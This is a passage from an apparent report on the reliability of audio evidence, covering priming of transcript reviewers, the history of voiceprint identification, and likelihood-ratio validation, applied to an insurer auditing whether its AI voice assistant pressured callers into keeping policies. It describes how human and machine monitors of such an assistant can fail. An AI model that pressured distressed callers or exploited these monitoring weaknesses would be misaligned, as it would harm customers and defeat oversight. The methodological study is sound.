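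When participants listened without being told what to listen for, only 10 (6.6%) had any opinion about what the words might be, and no two of them wrote the same thing. For three of the documentary's phrases, 58% to 70% of listeners reported hearing the phrase after Clements suggested it. Listeners also reported hearing four phrases that Clements had invented, though less often.

Listening again made participants more likely to accept the false phrases. Acceptance rose among those whom Clements falsely told that the audio had been enhanced, and it rose more among those simply asked to listen again. People with training in linguistics were just as susceptible and, on average, more confident in the false phrases. An overseer who replays a doubtful passage several times, or asks a colleague trained in linguistics, may become more certain without becoming more accurate.

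In the Bain experiment, 19 of the 50 students heard no words in the breathing when they listened without any suggestion. That number fell to seven after the first suggestion and six after the second. Similarly, if the caller only sobs but the transcript shows "okay", a reviewer who looks at the word while playing the sob may well hear it.

### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Fraser and Kinoshita attribute these results to how people understand speech. Listeners combine scattered acoustic clues with what they expect to hear, rather than assembling words from clearly separate sounds, and they rely more on expectation when the recording is worse. Because the result feels like hearing, even an honest and careful listener can be confident about a mishearing.

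A reviewer's agreement with a transcript is good evidence only if the reviewer would have disagreed with a wrong one. About half of the students accepted the false confession, so even if every listener accepts a correct transcript, agreement is only twice as likely when the transcript is right as when it is wrong. If the overseer initially thought a disputed word was as likely to be wrong as right, there is still a one-in-three chance that it is wrong after the reviewer agrees. Everyone accepted "Adelaide bank account", so agreement with it would have been no evidence that the transcript was right.

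A second reviewer who reads the same transcript adds less than it seems, because the transcript influences what both reviewers hear. Australian courts have relied on a similar arrangement, in which lawyers and judges check a police transcript against the recording before a jury uses it. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that this safeguard fails because the lawyers and judges have already read the transcript.

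A match is much stronger evidence if the reviewer wrote down the same words without having seen the transcript. None of the 50 students wrote the false confession without being shown it first. Such a match is still not conclusive, because a person and a recognizer can mishear the same syllables in the same way, as the 19 people who wrote "bank account" may have done.

### Clear speech and machine transcripts

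All of these priming experiments used passages that were hard or impossible to make out. Suggestion probably has much less effect on how people hear clear speech. In the covert recording, 93% of listeners wrote the word "money" before they were given any suggestions. Among those who transcribed the recording again, 83% of one group and 90% of the other still wrote it. Fraser did not suggest a different word in its place, so this is only weak evidence that people keep hearing clear words despite suggestion.

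The strength of the effect also varies with the phrase:

| Suggested phrase | Heard cold | Accepted after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 |
| "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 |
| "I shot the prick" | 0 of 50 | About half |
| "I can't breathe" | About a third of 50 | 84% when first, 68% when second |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the questions differed between experiments. But most people did not hear the pact, even on very bad audio, so the table does not support the idea that a transcript can make anyone hear whatever it says.

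Machine transcripts may be more persuasive than the phrase about the pact was. A recognizer's errors often make sense and sound like the real words, as in the York study of Punjabi English interviews, so they are more like "Adelaide bank account."

In a more direct test with a machine transcript, only 40% of participants corrected "Yeah I know" to "But yeah, no". The result covers one phrase and doesn't show whether the others misheard the words or weren't paying attention, but an overseer would miss the error in either case.

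The risk on the cancellation line therefore depends on who is speaking. The assistant's synthetic voice is clear, so a reviewer who reads along will probably notice if the transcript gets its words wrong. The caller is crying into a phone and is harder to make out, so the reviewer needs to listen to the caller's speech before reading the transcript of it.

Suggestion could also affect how reviewers hear tone. A reviewer who has just read a judge's remark that the assistant "speaks warmly" might hear warmth, and one who has read the sister's complaint might hear pressure. This is a guess, since the priming experiments tested words, but people often disagree about tone even without a suggestion, and that ambiguity makes priming possible.

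### Listening cold and releasing information in stages

People who listen cold, before seeing any transcript, summary or account of the case, can still be influenced by what they read next. The 50 students in the Bain experiment and the participants in Fraser's and Clements's experiments all listened cold first, and the suggestions still influenced many of them. Fraser and Kinoshita expect that comparing what they heard before and after reading a transcript makes listeners somewhat more critical, but they did not test this against a group that had read the transcript from the start.

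The main benefit of having reviewers write down what they hear before they read the transcript is a record that the transcript could not have influenced. If a reviewer writes "sobbing, no words" and later reports hearing "okay", the overseer can see that the reviewer reported the word only after reading it. Without the first note, the reviewer may sincerely remember having heard "okay" all along.

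Some forensic laboratories apply the same idea to everything an examiner learns about a case, in a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner records what the disputed evidence shows before seeing the comparison material, then receives further information in a planned order and notes any change of mind. Fraser and Kinoshita want a similar procedure for poor recordings, in which trained transcribers would start from the audio rather than a police transcript and consider what the police know only at a suitable point.

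For a disputed passage in the cancellation call, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The audio, with the surrounding lines and a gap for the disputed words | Any words heard, or none, and how each voice sounds |
| 2 | Neutral facts, such as the names of the insurer's policies | Any change, with the reason |
| 3 | The transcript's version and at least one alternative | Which version fits, if either |
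| 4 | The judge's verdict and the sister's complaint | A final view |

The overseer should give the most weight to the reviewer's first answer. Words the reviewer first reports at stage 3 mostly repeat the transcript's evidence, even if the reviewer is sure of them. Someone other than the reviewer has to find the passage and prepare the gap, because a reviewer who searches the transcript for the passage will already have read it. Giving the reviewer a ten-second clip also hints that something is wrong with it, so the overseer could mix in passages from ordinary calls.

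The experimental evidence for this order is mostly indirect. The priming studies show why an early suggestion is harmful, but they did not compare giving reviewers information in stages with giving it to them all at once. The summary study is closer to a direct test, because a second person working only from the audio repaired a summary better than one who also had the transcript. However, that result is about missing facts rather than misheard words.

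Cold listeners can also miss words that are there, because context can help people hear them. Even the best human transcribers missed much of the noisy band rehearsal, so a cold reviewer who hears nothing hasn't shown that nobody spoke. The neutral facts at stage 2 should help reviewers recover some of what they missed. For example, a reviewer may be unable to make out a policy name they have never come across.

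The procedure is too slow for every call, but it takes only a few minutes when a decision depends on a word or two. Two people who haven't seen the transcript could each listen to the part of the call where it has the caller saying "okay" and write down what they hear. If neither writes "okay", the insurer should not treat the transcript as proof that the caller agreed to keep the policy.

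## Voiceprints: how forensic experts came to claim too much

A reviewer who can't trust their ears might prefer to examine a visual representation of the sound, such as a spectrogram. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, a scientist at Bell Laboratories, reported that people could identify speakers by comparing spectrograms, which he called voiceprints, and that fewer than 1% of their identifications were wrong. As Jones recounts in *Evidence vel non The Non Sense of Voiceprint Identification* (1973), Kersta also claimed that "everyone's voiceprint is as unique as his fingerprint."

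Kersta later left Bell and founded Voiceprint Laboratories, which sold spectrographs (the machines that draw spectrograms) and trained police officers to use them. He also testified in court as an expert, so in the early cases judges heard much of what they knew about the method's accuracy from the man selling it.

### How an examiner matched two voices

A spectrograph played a short piece of tape repeatedly. Each time, it picked out one narrow band of frequencies, and a stylus darkened the paper wherever that band was strong. Vowels appeared as dark bars whose height and slope depended on both the word and the speaker. An examiner printed the same words from two recordings and looked for similarities in features such as the bars, the gaps between sounds and the length of each sound.

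*Reed v. State* (1978), a decision of the Court of Appeals of Maryland, describes one such comparison. A rapist had phoned his victim repeatedly, and she had recorded seven of the calls. The police made a suspect, James Reed, read the caller's words into a telephone. An examiner from the Michigan State Police listened to the tapes, chose 138 of the 2,162 words and made voiceprints of them. He rated one comparison excellent, 20 very good, 37 good and 35 fair, and concluded from these that the voices were the same.

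The examiner required at least ten points of similarity, apparently regardless of how many words he compared. Kersta had told a court that he needed at least 16, and another time he said 20. Jones found no explanation of how Kersta had chosen these figures. A fixed minimum is easier to reach with 138 words than with five, and ten similarities mean little unless someone has counted how many two different speakers would share.

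Kersta's treatment of differences was more troubling. *Voice Identification Research*, a 1971 report by the Michigan State Police, explains that he matched spectrograms by their similarities and disregarded the differences, which he assumed were normal variation in one person's speech. An examiner who strictly followed that rule could never find evidence against a match.

### Why a voice is not like a fingerprint

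The ridges on a fingertip form before birth and keep their pattern for life. A smudge can hide part of the pattern, but it doesn't turn one person's print into another's. A spectrogram, by contrast, is a picture of how a person spoke on one occasion, and nobody says a word twice in exactly the same way. The examiner in Reed's case testified that if someone said the same word on fifty consecutive days, he would expect no two spectrograms to be identical.

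Recording conditions also alter a spectrogram more deeply than a smudge alters a fingerprint, because telephones and tape recorders can distort the frequency, loudness and timing that a spectrogram shows. Spectrograms also depend more on the word than on the speaker, so two people saying "you" can produce spectrograms that look alike to a jury.

Identifying people by voice may still be possible, but an examiner has to decide whether two pictures differ more than one person's speech normally would, which requires knowing how much people's speech varies. Fingerprint examiners also have to make judgments, but they start from a pattern that stays the same.

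### How Kersta got such good results

Kersta's examiners chose from closed sets, in which the unknown speaker was always one of the candidates, so they only had to find the closest match. A detective usually doesn't know whether the caller is among the suspects, and if the caller isn't, the closest match is an innocent person. In *United States v. Raymond* (1972), the federal district court in Washington, D.C., noted another criticism, that Kersta's speakers were easier to tell apart because they differed in accent, age and background.

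Other researchers got much higher error rates. In a 1968 study by Stevens and colleagues, observers often matched a voice to one of eight reference speakers when it belonged to none of them. It also found that listening was more accurate than comparing spectrograms. The observers had very little training, so trained examiners would probably have done better.

Oscar Tosi, a speech scientist at Michigan State University, tested nine people whom Kersta had trained. They had to pick one speaker out of 50 based on five words, and were wrong about 6% of the time. Individual error rates ranged from zero to 14%, so the method's accuracy depended heavily on who was using it, even among Kersta's students.

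Kersta made at least one serious mistake, according to Jones. New York police had recorded an unknown man phoning a known gambler, and Kersta matched the voice to a police inspector. The inspector told a grand jury that he remembered no such call, and the department demoted him to captain. Six months later, the inspector and his lawyer found a former detective who let the police record his voice. Kersta's company then matched the original call to the detective.

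### The Michigan State study

Tosi then ran a far larger test, finishing in 1970. The U.S. Department of Justice paid for it through the Michigan State Police, who had been offering voice identification to other police forces since 1967. Their stated goals included establishing the technique as an aid to law enforcement and validating Kersta's method, so they were hoping for a particular answer. But even Jones, a severe critic of voiceprints, acknowledged that the experiment was well designed.

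Tosi's team drew 250 speakers from about 25,000 male students at the university. All spoke General American English without noticeable speech defects. The speakers recorded nine common words in two sessions, saying them in isolation, in a fixed sentence and in varying sentences. The team made some recordings directly on tape and others through a telephone line, in a quiet or noisy room.

The 29 examiners had answered newspaper advertisements, passed a screening test and trained for about a month. They worked alone or in groups of two or three, comparing spectrograms of an unknown voice with those of 10, 20 or 40 known ones, and were not allowed to listen to the voices. Each trial took an average of 15 minutes. In closed trials they knew the speaker was among the candidates, while in open trials he might not be. They had to answer every time, even if they were unsure, and then rate their confidence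 on a four-point scale.

The study comprised 34,992 trials. These are some of the results from the first half, in which the examiners had all nine words:

| Type of trial | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Closed, recordings from the same session, words in isolation | 0.5% |
| Open, recordings from different sessions, same sentences | About 14% |
| Open, recordings from different sessions, different sentences | 18.3% |
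| As in the row above, counting only trials where the speaker was among the candidates | 29.0% |

The first row is close to Kersta's test, and Tosi's examiners matched his result. Kersta's error rate of less than 1% was therefore probably genuine, but it applied to a task that detectives don't face.

The trials in the middle rows are closer to police work. In these, examiners falsely identified someone about 5% to 6% of the time and failed to recognize the right speaker about 10% to 12% of the time. Experts and courts later quoted these figures as the method's error rates.

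### What the 6% figure meant

The 6% and 12% are shares of all the open trials, including those in which examiners couldn't have missed the speaker because he wasn't among the candidates. With different sentences, they missed him in 11.83% of all the open trials. In the trials that included him, they missed him 23.66% of the time and named the wrong man another 5.35% of the time. The miss rate is exactly twice as high in those trials, which implies that he was absent from half of the total. When he was absent, the published totals imply that the examiners named an innocent man about 7.5% of the time.

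A court also needs to know how often an examiner who declares a match is wrong. In 1,000 such trials, the speaker would be among the candidates in 500, and the examiners would correctly identify him in about 355 of those. They would name the wrong man in about 64 of all 1,000 trials, so about 15% of their 419 identifications would be false. The more often the police submitted only innocent suspects, the higher that share would be.

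Tosi pointed out that the examiners had rated about 60% of their wrong answers as uncertain. He reasoned that false identifications would have fallen from about 6% to 2.4% if the examiners had been free to withhold those answers. In *United States v. Raymond*, the court accepted this argument and put the margin of error at about 2%.

But withholding uncertain answers also removes some correct ones. Suppose the examiners had been certain of all 355 correct identifications and uncertain about 60% of the 64 false ones. Withholding the uncertain answers would still have left about 26 false identifications, or 7% of all the identifications left. If the examiners had been uncertain about some of the correct answers too, as seems likely, the share of false ones would be higher.

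### Whether real casework would be more accurate

Tosi argued, with some good reason, that professional examiners would do better than his students. Professionals had years of experience, could spend hours on a case, and could ask for more speech. They could listen to the voices as well as look at the spectrograms, and they could decline to decide. Ernest Nash, who ran the Michigan police unit, had made about 180 positive identifications and 450 eliminations in some 1,250 comparisons, and reached no definite decision in the rest. Tosi testified that the chance of Nash making a false identification was "negligible."

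Six scientists had already reviewed the evidence on voiceprints for a committee of the Acoustical Society of America. *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms* (Denes, Bolt and colleagues, 1970), written before Tosi's results were available, concluded that the existing experiments did not establish that the method was reliable. The same six then examined Tosi's study, on which one of them, Kenneth Stevens, had been a consultant. They reached the same conclusion in a second article with the same main title (Bolt, Cooper and colleagues, 1973).

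Their main objection was that Tosi had no measurements to support his argument. He had not tested professional examiners on voices whose speakers he knew for certain, or measured how much listening helped or how the error rate changed when examiners were more cautious. Each of his reasons was plausible, but even together they did not justify calling a measured error rate of 6% "negligible."

Speakers in casework should also be harder to identify than those in the laboratory. Tosi's speakers were calm, cooperative students. A caller may be frightened, drunk or disguising his voice, and a suspect has good reason to sound different when the police record him. Even in Tosi's study, the error rate rose from about 5% to 12% when the recordings came from different sessions, and from about 4% to 13% when the students spoke the words in varying sentences instead of in isolation. Bolt and colleagues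 inferred that anything likely to alter a person's speech would increase the errors. They also noted that Tosi's panels, given the same task, often disagreed about what counted as a match.

The court in *Raymond* praised Tosi for using similar voices, which made his test harder than Kersta's. But the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, who cautiously supported the method after reading Tosi's study, warned that members of a neighborhood gang might sound more alike than 250 students from different backgrounds. Tosi's study also included no women.

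Tosi replied that his critics had never examined voices in real cases. But experience is a weak defense if the examiner rarely finds out which answers were right. The Michigan police had identified 105 people by 1970, and reported that in 30 cases the person later confessed or made admissions. They had found no proof that any of the 105 identifications was wrong. Bolt and colleagues did not accept this as a reliable check. The people whose voices reached Nash were already suspects, so many of them were probably guilty, and an examiner with no skill would often have agreed with the other evidence.

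Scientists also agreed less about voiceprints than courts believed. Ladefoged testified that other scientists broadly shared his favorable view, but he later told Jones that he had been wrong and that several colleagues had since corrected him. Nash estimated that the defense offered no opposing testimony on reliability in about 80% of the 25 cases in which courts had admitted voiceprints by mid-1973.

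Tosi told the Maryland court that the voiceprint method was reliable only with an honest examiner who gave probabilities in doubtful cases, and that "otherwise it would be a disaster." But in *New Developments in Voice Identification*, Tosi (1981) still maintained that professional examiners could use it reliably in court, even though nobody had tested some of the conditions they would face.

### The 1979 report and the FBI

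In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dispute. The Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, appointed eight experts in acoustics, speech, electronics and law. They published their report in February 1979. Koenig, an FBI agent, summarized it for other police officers.

The committee agreed that listening and spectrograms both give some information about who is speaking. But it found that accuracy varied widely with the voices, the recordings, the equipment, the examiner's skill and what the examiner knew about the case. Researchers had measured error rates for only a few combinations of these conditions. The committee concluded that nobody could give an objective error rate for most of the real cases examined by then, and that any figure offered for a particular case was little better than an informed guess.

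It also found too little evidence for the method's central assumption, that speech varies less, or differently, within one person than between people. It took no position on whether courts should admit voiceprints, but recommended that if they did, someone should explain these limits to the judge or jury.

The committee wanted a national body to test examiners and certify their competence. The examiners already had an organization for this, the International Association of Voice Identification, but the committee thought its membership was too narrow.

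According to Morrison and Thompson's *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, the FBI stopped using voiceprints in court after the report but kept using them to guide investigations until 2011. It then switched to automatic systems, again only for investigations.

A method that isn't good enough for a verdict can still be worth using for leads. If a detective follows a false lead, other evidence may expose the mistake, whereas a jury may have no further chance to check. Similarly, an insurer could let a weak judge choose which calls a person hears, but not decide whether the assistant pressured anyone. A lead can still do damage, though, as it did to the New York inspector, who lost his rank without a trial.

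### David Shawn Pope

Other experts kept testifying after the FBI withdrew. In July 1985 a man raped a woman at knifepoint in her apartment in Garland, Texas. Over the next few days a man whose voice she recognized as the rapist's phoned her several times, and she recorded some of the calls. A month later the police arrested David Shawn Pope, who had been evicted from the same apartment complex and was sometimes sleeping in his car there.

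*Pope v. State* (1988), a Texas appeals court decision, describes the evidence. The woman had failed to pick Pope out of a set of photographs, but she identified him in a live lineup and again in court. Police had found a knife in his car that resembled one missing from her kitchen. Pope had agreed to be recorded reading from transcripts of the calls because he expected the comparison to clear him. Henry Truby, who had a doctorate in acoustic phonetics and 40 years in the field, compared the spectrograms and testified that the voice on the woman's tapes was Pope's. A defense expert disputed the method, but the jury convicted Pope, and he was sentenced to 45 years.

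The appeals court avoided deciding whether the trial judge should have admitted the voiceprints. It held that the other evidence was overwhelming and that the spectrograms had not contributed to the conviction. Justice McClung dissented, repeating an earlier court's warning that "the apparent objectivity of the machine" can make a subjective opinion seem more certain than it is.

In 1999 an anonymous caller told prosecutors that Pope was innocent. DNA from the rape kit excluded him and matched a convicted rapist, as the Innocence Project reports in *Freed in Dallas* (2009). The governor pardoned Pope on February 2, 2001, after he had spent 15 years in prison.

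The DNA showed who committed the rape but not who made the calls. The caller was very probably the rapist, though, because the woman recognized the same voice throughout, and one caller knew that a man had come to the door the night before the rape and asked for "Pat". If so, Truby was wrong. It is less clear how much his mistake mattered, because the woman had also identified Pope by sight and by voice. At the least, his testimony appeared to give the jury independent scientific support for a false identification.

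The case did not end the use of voiceprint evidence either. *David Pope*, an account from Santa Clara University, says that courts stopped admitting it soon after Pope's trial, but Morrison and Thompson cite an Alaska ruling that allowed it as late as 1999.

### Which of these errors can recur

In Miller and colleagues' audit of machine judges, Gemini-3-Pro did far better when it could compare two recordings than when it had only one, as it would on the insurer's calls. A vendor who quoted only the pairwise score would be repeating Kersta's mistake with closed sets, which was to report accuracy on an easier task than the real one.

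Kersta's 1%, Tosi's 6% and the court's 2% all had some basis in tests, but they became misleading when people applied them to cases with different voices, recordings and examiners. The same can easily happen with transcripts. For example, Whisper's low word error rate on clear synthetic speech is a poor guide to how well it transcribes a crying caller.

Voiceprint Laboratories trained the people who bought its machines, and examiners set up an association to certify one another. A machine judge has no examiner to certify, so that exact arrangement can't recur. But the conflict of interest remains when a developer tests its own product and decides what to publish, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live. A vendor might also train the insurer's staff to read its reports, and would have little reason to emphasize the misses.

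Mistaking an opinion for a measurement may be the hardest of these errors to avoid. A spectrogram is a measurement, and it lent authority to the examiner's opinion about it. Machine reports can make opinion even harder to tell from measurement, because TRACE's emotion scores and GSRM's pitch levels look like instrument readings but are models' judgments. Truby's opponents could look at the same spectrograms and disagree with him, but an overseer who receives only a score has no such evidence to examine.

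Because nobody had tested Nash, Tosi could claim that Nash was better than the people in the experiment. That argument should be much harder to make about software. An insurer can test the same version of a judge that it will use on its calls, with the same instructions and the same option to withhold an answer, on a scale that would have taken Tosi's examiners years. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. It would also need recordings for which it already knows whether the assistant pressed the caller. The judge's own past verdicts can't provide that knowledge, just as the Michigan police files couldn't.

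## How error rates in voice comparison are measured

Since the voiceprint era, forensic scientists have developed accuracy measures that are harder to misuse than Tosi's 6%. Much of this work concerns software that compares two voice recordings. Since around 2000, more and more researchers and practitioners have reported the strength of the evidence as a number, according to *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021).

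### Why a method has no single error rate

Voice comparison software gives each pair of recordings a score. To get a yes-or-no answer, someone has to choose a threshold and count every score above it as a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and if it is so high that the program never declares a match, the false-alarm rate is zero. A vendor can therefore make either rate as low as it likes.

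Testers often quote the equal error rate, which is the rate of false alarms and misses at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It is convenient for ranking programs, but few users would want that threshold. For example, an insurer about to accuse a customer of lying should care more about false alarms than misses.

Error rates also depend on the recordings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, warn that systems with very good benchmark scores can do much worse in other conditions. They want developers to test how systems perform when factors such as speaking style, emotion, age, recording equipment and length of speech vary. As with transcription, an average error rate can hide large differences between individual speakers (*CoLMbo-SV*, 2026).

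Saying that the program "is wrong 3% of the time" therefore leaves out most of what an overseer needs. A more useful statement is that, at a given threshold, the program wrongly matched 3% of pairs of 30-second phone recordings of different women speaking Australian English.

### What a likelihood ratio means

Suppose the insurer has a recording in which someone agrees to keep a policy, and the policyholder denies making the call. The insurer also has a recording that is certainly of the policyholder. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival:

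likelihood ratio = probability of the voices' measured properties if one person spoke in both recordings ÷ probability of those properties if two different people spoke

The top of the fraction depends on how similar the voices are, and the bottom on how common such voices are. Two recordings can be very similar and still provide weak evidence if many people sound like that. Gray and Kopp of Bell Laboratories recognized this long before Kersta promoted voiceprints. Yang and colleagues recount that, in a classified 1944 report, the two suggested collecting data on how common different features of speech were. Kersta largely dropped the idea in his simpler method.

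"Different people" needs a definition too. The relevant population is the group the caller would have come from if the policyholder didn't make the call. If the only other suspect is the policyholder's sister, who sounds much like her, the ratio will probably be lower than if the caller could have been any woman in the country. An expert has to state which population they assumed when calculating the ratio.

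A likelihood ratio of 100 doesn't mean that there is a 99% chance that the policyholder made the call. It has to be combined with the odds before anyone compared the voices:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

A likelihood ratio of 100 raises prior odds of 1 to 10,000 to posterior odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1% that the policyholder made the call. The prior odds could be this low if 10,000 other people were each as likely as the policyholder to have made it. Even with a perfectly calibrated program, up to about 100 of those people could have voices that produced a ratio of 100 or more. If the prior odds were even, the same ratio would give a probability of about 99%.

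The expert can estimate the ratio from the recordings, but the prior odds depend on the rest of the case, such as who had access to the phone and who knew the policy number. The court, or here the insurer, is responsible for setting those odds.

### Scoring likelihood ratios

To test a program that produces likelihood ratios, researchers give it pairs of recordings for which they know the answer. Same-speaker pairs should get ratios well above 1, and different-speaker pairs should get ratios well below 1. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalizes each ratio (LR) according to how far it points in the wrong direction:

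Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

A lower Cllr is better. A program that always outputs a likelihood ratio of 1, and so provides no information, gets a penalty of log₂(2) = 1 for every pair and a Cllr of 1. Cllr averages the penalties for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs separately because a test usually has far more different-speaker pairs, which would otherwise dominate the result.

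Here is an invented test with six pairs:

| True answer | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 100 | 0.01 |
| Same speaker | 10 | 0.14 |
| Same speaker | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Different speakers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Different speakers | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Different speakers | 4 | 2.32 |

The average penalty is 0.58 for the same-speaker pairs and 0.82 for the others, so the Cllr is about 0.70. If the program had output 1,000 for the last pair instead of 4, the penalty for that pair would rise to 9.97. That one confident error would raise the Cllr to about 1.98, which is worse than the Cllr of a program that provides no information.

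With a threshold of 1, both versions of the program have the same yes-or-no error rates. Each misses one same-speaker pair in three and raises a false alarm on one different-speaker pair in three. But an insurer that received a ratio of 1,000 would be much more likely to accuse the wrong person than one that received a ratio of 4.

A program can also be good at separating same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs but overstate or understate the evidence. If it is well calibrated, a ratio of 10, for example, comes up ten times as often for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs. Developers can correct poor calibration by adding a final step to adjust the ratios, using further pairs with known answers.

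Researchers now also use Cllr outside voice comparison. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) cites a review that found Cllr was used in every study it covered on identifying authors by writing style, and in most of those on speaker recognition.

### A validation from start to finish

Validating a method means testing it on cases with known answers, under the conditions in which people will use it. *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a validation for a real case that resembles the insurer's. A woman had phoned several call centers from a mobile phone, and the question was whether she was also the speaker on other recorded calls. All the speakers of interest were women who spoke Australian English.

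The team first marked the stretches of each call in which the woman was speaking. One person marked the disputed calls and another marked the calls from the known speaker, so neither could form an opinion by listening closely to both sets. A third person checked all the markings, waiting two months between the two sets.

The team then needed recordings of other women whose identities it knew, so it used a database of 233 female Australian speakers, each recorded at least twice, at least a week apart. These were clean microphone recordings, so the researchers ran them through software that imitated the phone networks and file compression in the case. They also cut the recordings standing in for the disputed calls to between 5 and 180 seconds of speech.

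The team trained parts of the program on recordings of 125 of the women and used recordings of the other 108 for calibration and testing. Among those 108, comparing each woman's first session with her own later sessions gave 108 same-speaker pairs, and comparing it with the other women's later sessions gave 11,556 different-speaker pairs. When testing a pair, the team left the speakers in that pair out of the calibration data, because a program usually does better on voices it has learned from.

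Before this test, the researchers had run a similar one with male speakers. If the program had done badly, they could have changed it without tuning it to the women's recordings. It did well, so they did not change it.

These are some of the results, as ranges across three kinds of phone recording:

| Length of disputed speech | Cllr, women | Cllr, men |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.37–0.46 | 0.33–0.38 |
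| 30 seconds | 0.12–0.15 | 0.09–0.10 |
| 90 seconds | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 180 seconds | 0.07–0.10 | 0.06–0.08 |

The same program was several times better with 90 seconds of speech than with five, and speech beyond 90 seconds helped little. It also did better on men than on women. Weber and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the program's training, real differences between men's and women's speech, or the larger number of women in the test.

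The team also drew Tippett plots, which show every ratio from the test as two curves, one for same-speaker pairs and one for different-speaker pairs. With five seconds of speech, the ratios reached the hundreds in either direction. The test would therefore not have supported a ratio of 100,000 for a five-second clip in the real case.

The 11,556 different-speaker pairs are weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs, because they all come from 108 women. One woman with a common kind of voice could cause errors in many pairs. The lead practitioner also had to judge whether relaxed conversations in the database were similar enough to the calls in the case.

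For the cancellation line, the most important limit is that the team had removed from the real calls any speech that seemed agitated or had raised vocal effort. That was sensible, since the database had little to compare it with, but the test therefore gives no error rate for a crying caller. A disputed "okay" would also last much less than five seconds.

### Ten programs on the same recordings

If every laboratory uses its own recordings, nobody can tell whether a better score reflects a better program or an easier test. In *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*, Morrison and Enzinger (2016) therefore invited laboratories to use one shared set of recordings that imitated the conditions of a real case. The disputed recording was a 46-second landline call with other people talking in the background. The known recording was a 126-second interview in an echoing room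 with a noisy ventilation system. The test set contained recordings of 61 Australian men, which formed 111 same-speaker pairs and 6,720 different-speaker pairs.

In a concluding article with the same main title, Morrison and Enzinger (2019) reported the best version of each program:

| Program | Cllr | Part of Cllr due to poor calibration | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | 0.593 | 0.198 | 12.6% |
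| MSR GMM-UBM | 0.576 | 0.132 | 13.9% |
| MSR GMM i-vector | 0.449 | 0.148 | 8.5% |
| Batvox 4.1 | 0.365 | 0.048 | 9.6% |
| Phonexia XL3 | 0.294 | 0.063 | 6.6% |
| Nuance 9.2 | 0.285 | 0.124 | 4.7% |
| VOCALISE 2017B | 0.267 | 0.029 | 7.0% |
| Nuance 11.1 | 0.255 | 0.130 | 3.1% |
| VOCALISE 2019A | 0.246 | 0.057 | 5.3% |
| Phonexia BETA4 | 0.208 | 0.110 | 2.2% |

A perfectly calibrated program that could give only two answers would score 0.593 if it were wrong about 14% of the time, and 0.208 if it were wrong about 3% of the time. Programs that used newer technology generally did better, as did those that laboratories had adjusted using recordings from the same conditions as the case. Weber and colleagues' program later equaled the best score, 0.208.

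Equal error rate and Cllr can rank programs differently. Nuance 11.1 had less than half the equal error rate of VOCALISE 2017B, but their Cllr scores were almost the same because about half of Nuance's score came from poor calibration. An overseer who only wants to rank recordings by how suspicious they are might reasonably choose Nuance, but would have to recalibrate it before relying on the strength of evidence it reports.

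These scores probably overstate the programs' performance a little, because Morrison and Enzinger chose the best version of each program by its score on that same test. They also caution that the results come from the conditions of a single case, and that developers may soon update or replace even the newest programs.

Calibration remains a problem in more recent work. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) describes a study in which a neural network lowered the Cllr for comparing male speakers from 0.189 to 0.163, but its likelihood ratios were still not perfectly calibrated. The study used different recordings from those used for the table, so these scores don't show that the network is better than the programs listed there.

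### When a program is good enough to use

The 2021 consensus on validation, which had 13 authors and seven further supporters, recommends test data that represent the relevant population and reflect the conditions of both recordings in the case. Deciding whether the data do so is a matter of judgment, so the expert should explain that decision to the court and describe the data well enough for someone else to challenge it. Under the consensus, experts should not compare the recordings at all if they can't find or create suitable data, or if the program turns out to be poorly calibrated.

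Morrison and colleagues argue that the only justified upper limit for Cllr is 1, which looks surprisingly lenient because a program that scored 0.70 in a proper test would pass. They reason that a well-calibrated program with little information will produce likelihood ratios close to 1, which should change the court's mind only slightly. Weak evidence can also add up, since three independent pieces with ratios of 3, 4 and 5 have a combined ratio of 60.

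This argument is sound if the program is well calibrated for the case, but a Cllr below 1 does not guarantee that. The expert also has to look for bias in the Tippett plot and check that the ratio in the case is not far outside the range in the test. If the test ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100, a ratio of 10,000 would probably be due to a mistake, such as test speakers from the wrong population. An overseer can also multiply ratios only if they come from separate sources of evidence, because two programs that analyze the same recording could make the same error.

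The consensus applies only to programs that produce numerical ratios, and many experts still compare voices by listening and measuring features of the speech. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) argues that this approach can be validated by testing the competence of the expert who uses it, and that there is more than one acceptable way to show that a method works.

### Yes-or-no error rates or likelihood ratios

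In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported to the US government on forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints and bullet marks. It argued that a match has no value as evidence until researchers have measured how often the method matches samples from different sources (its false positive rate) and how often it matches samples from the same source (its sensitivity).

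PCAST did not accept experience as a substitute. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of only one mistake in that many identifications. This assumes that every mistake had been discovered, and the Michigan police's record on voiceprints had the same flaw. Later FBI studies pointed to an error rate of one in several hundred.

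For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, PCAST called for black-box studies, in which many examiners work through many cases with known answers and researchers count the errors without trying to follow the reasoning. People with no stake in the result should run or oversee the studies, fix the design in advance and release the data. A vendor's private test of its own judge would not meet these conditions.

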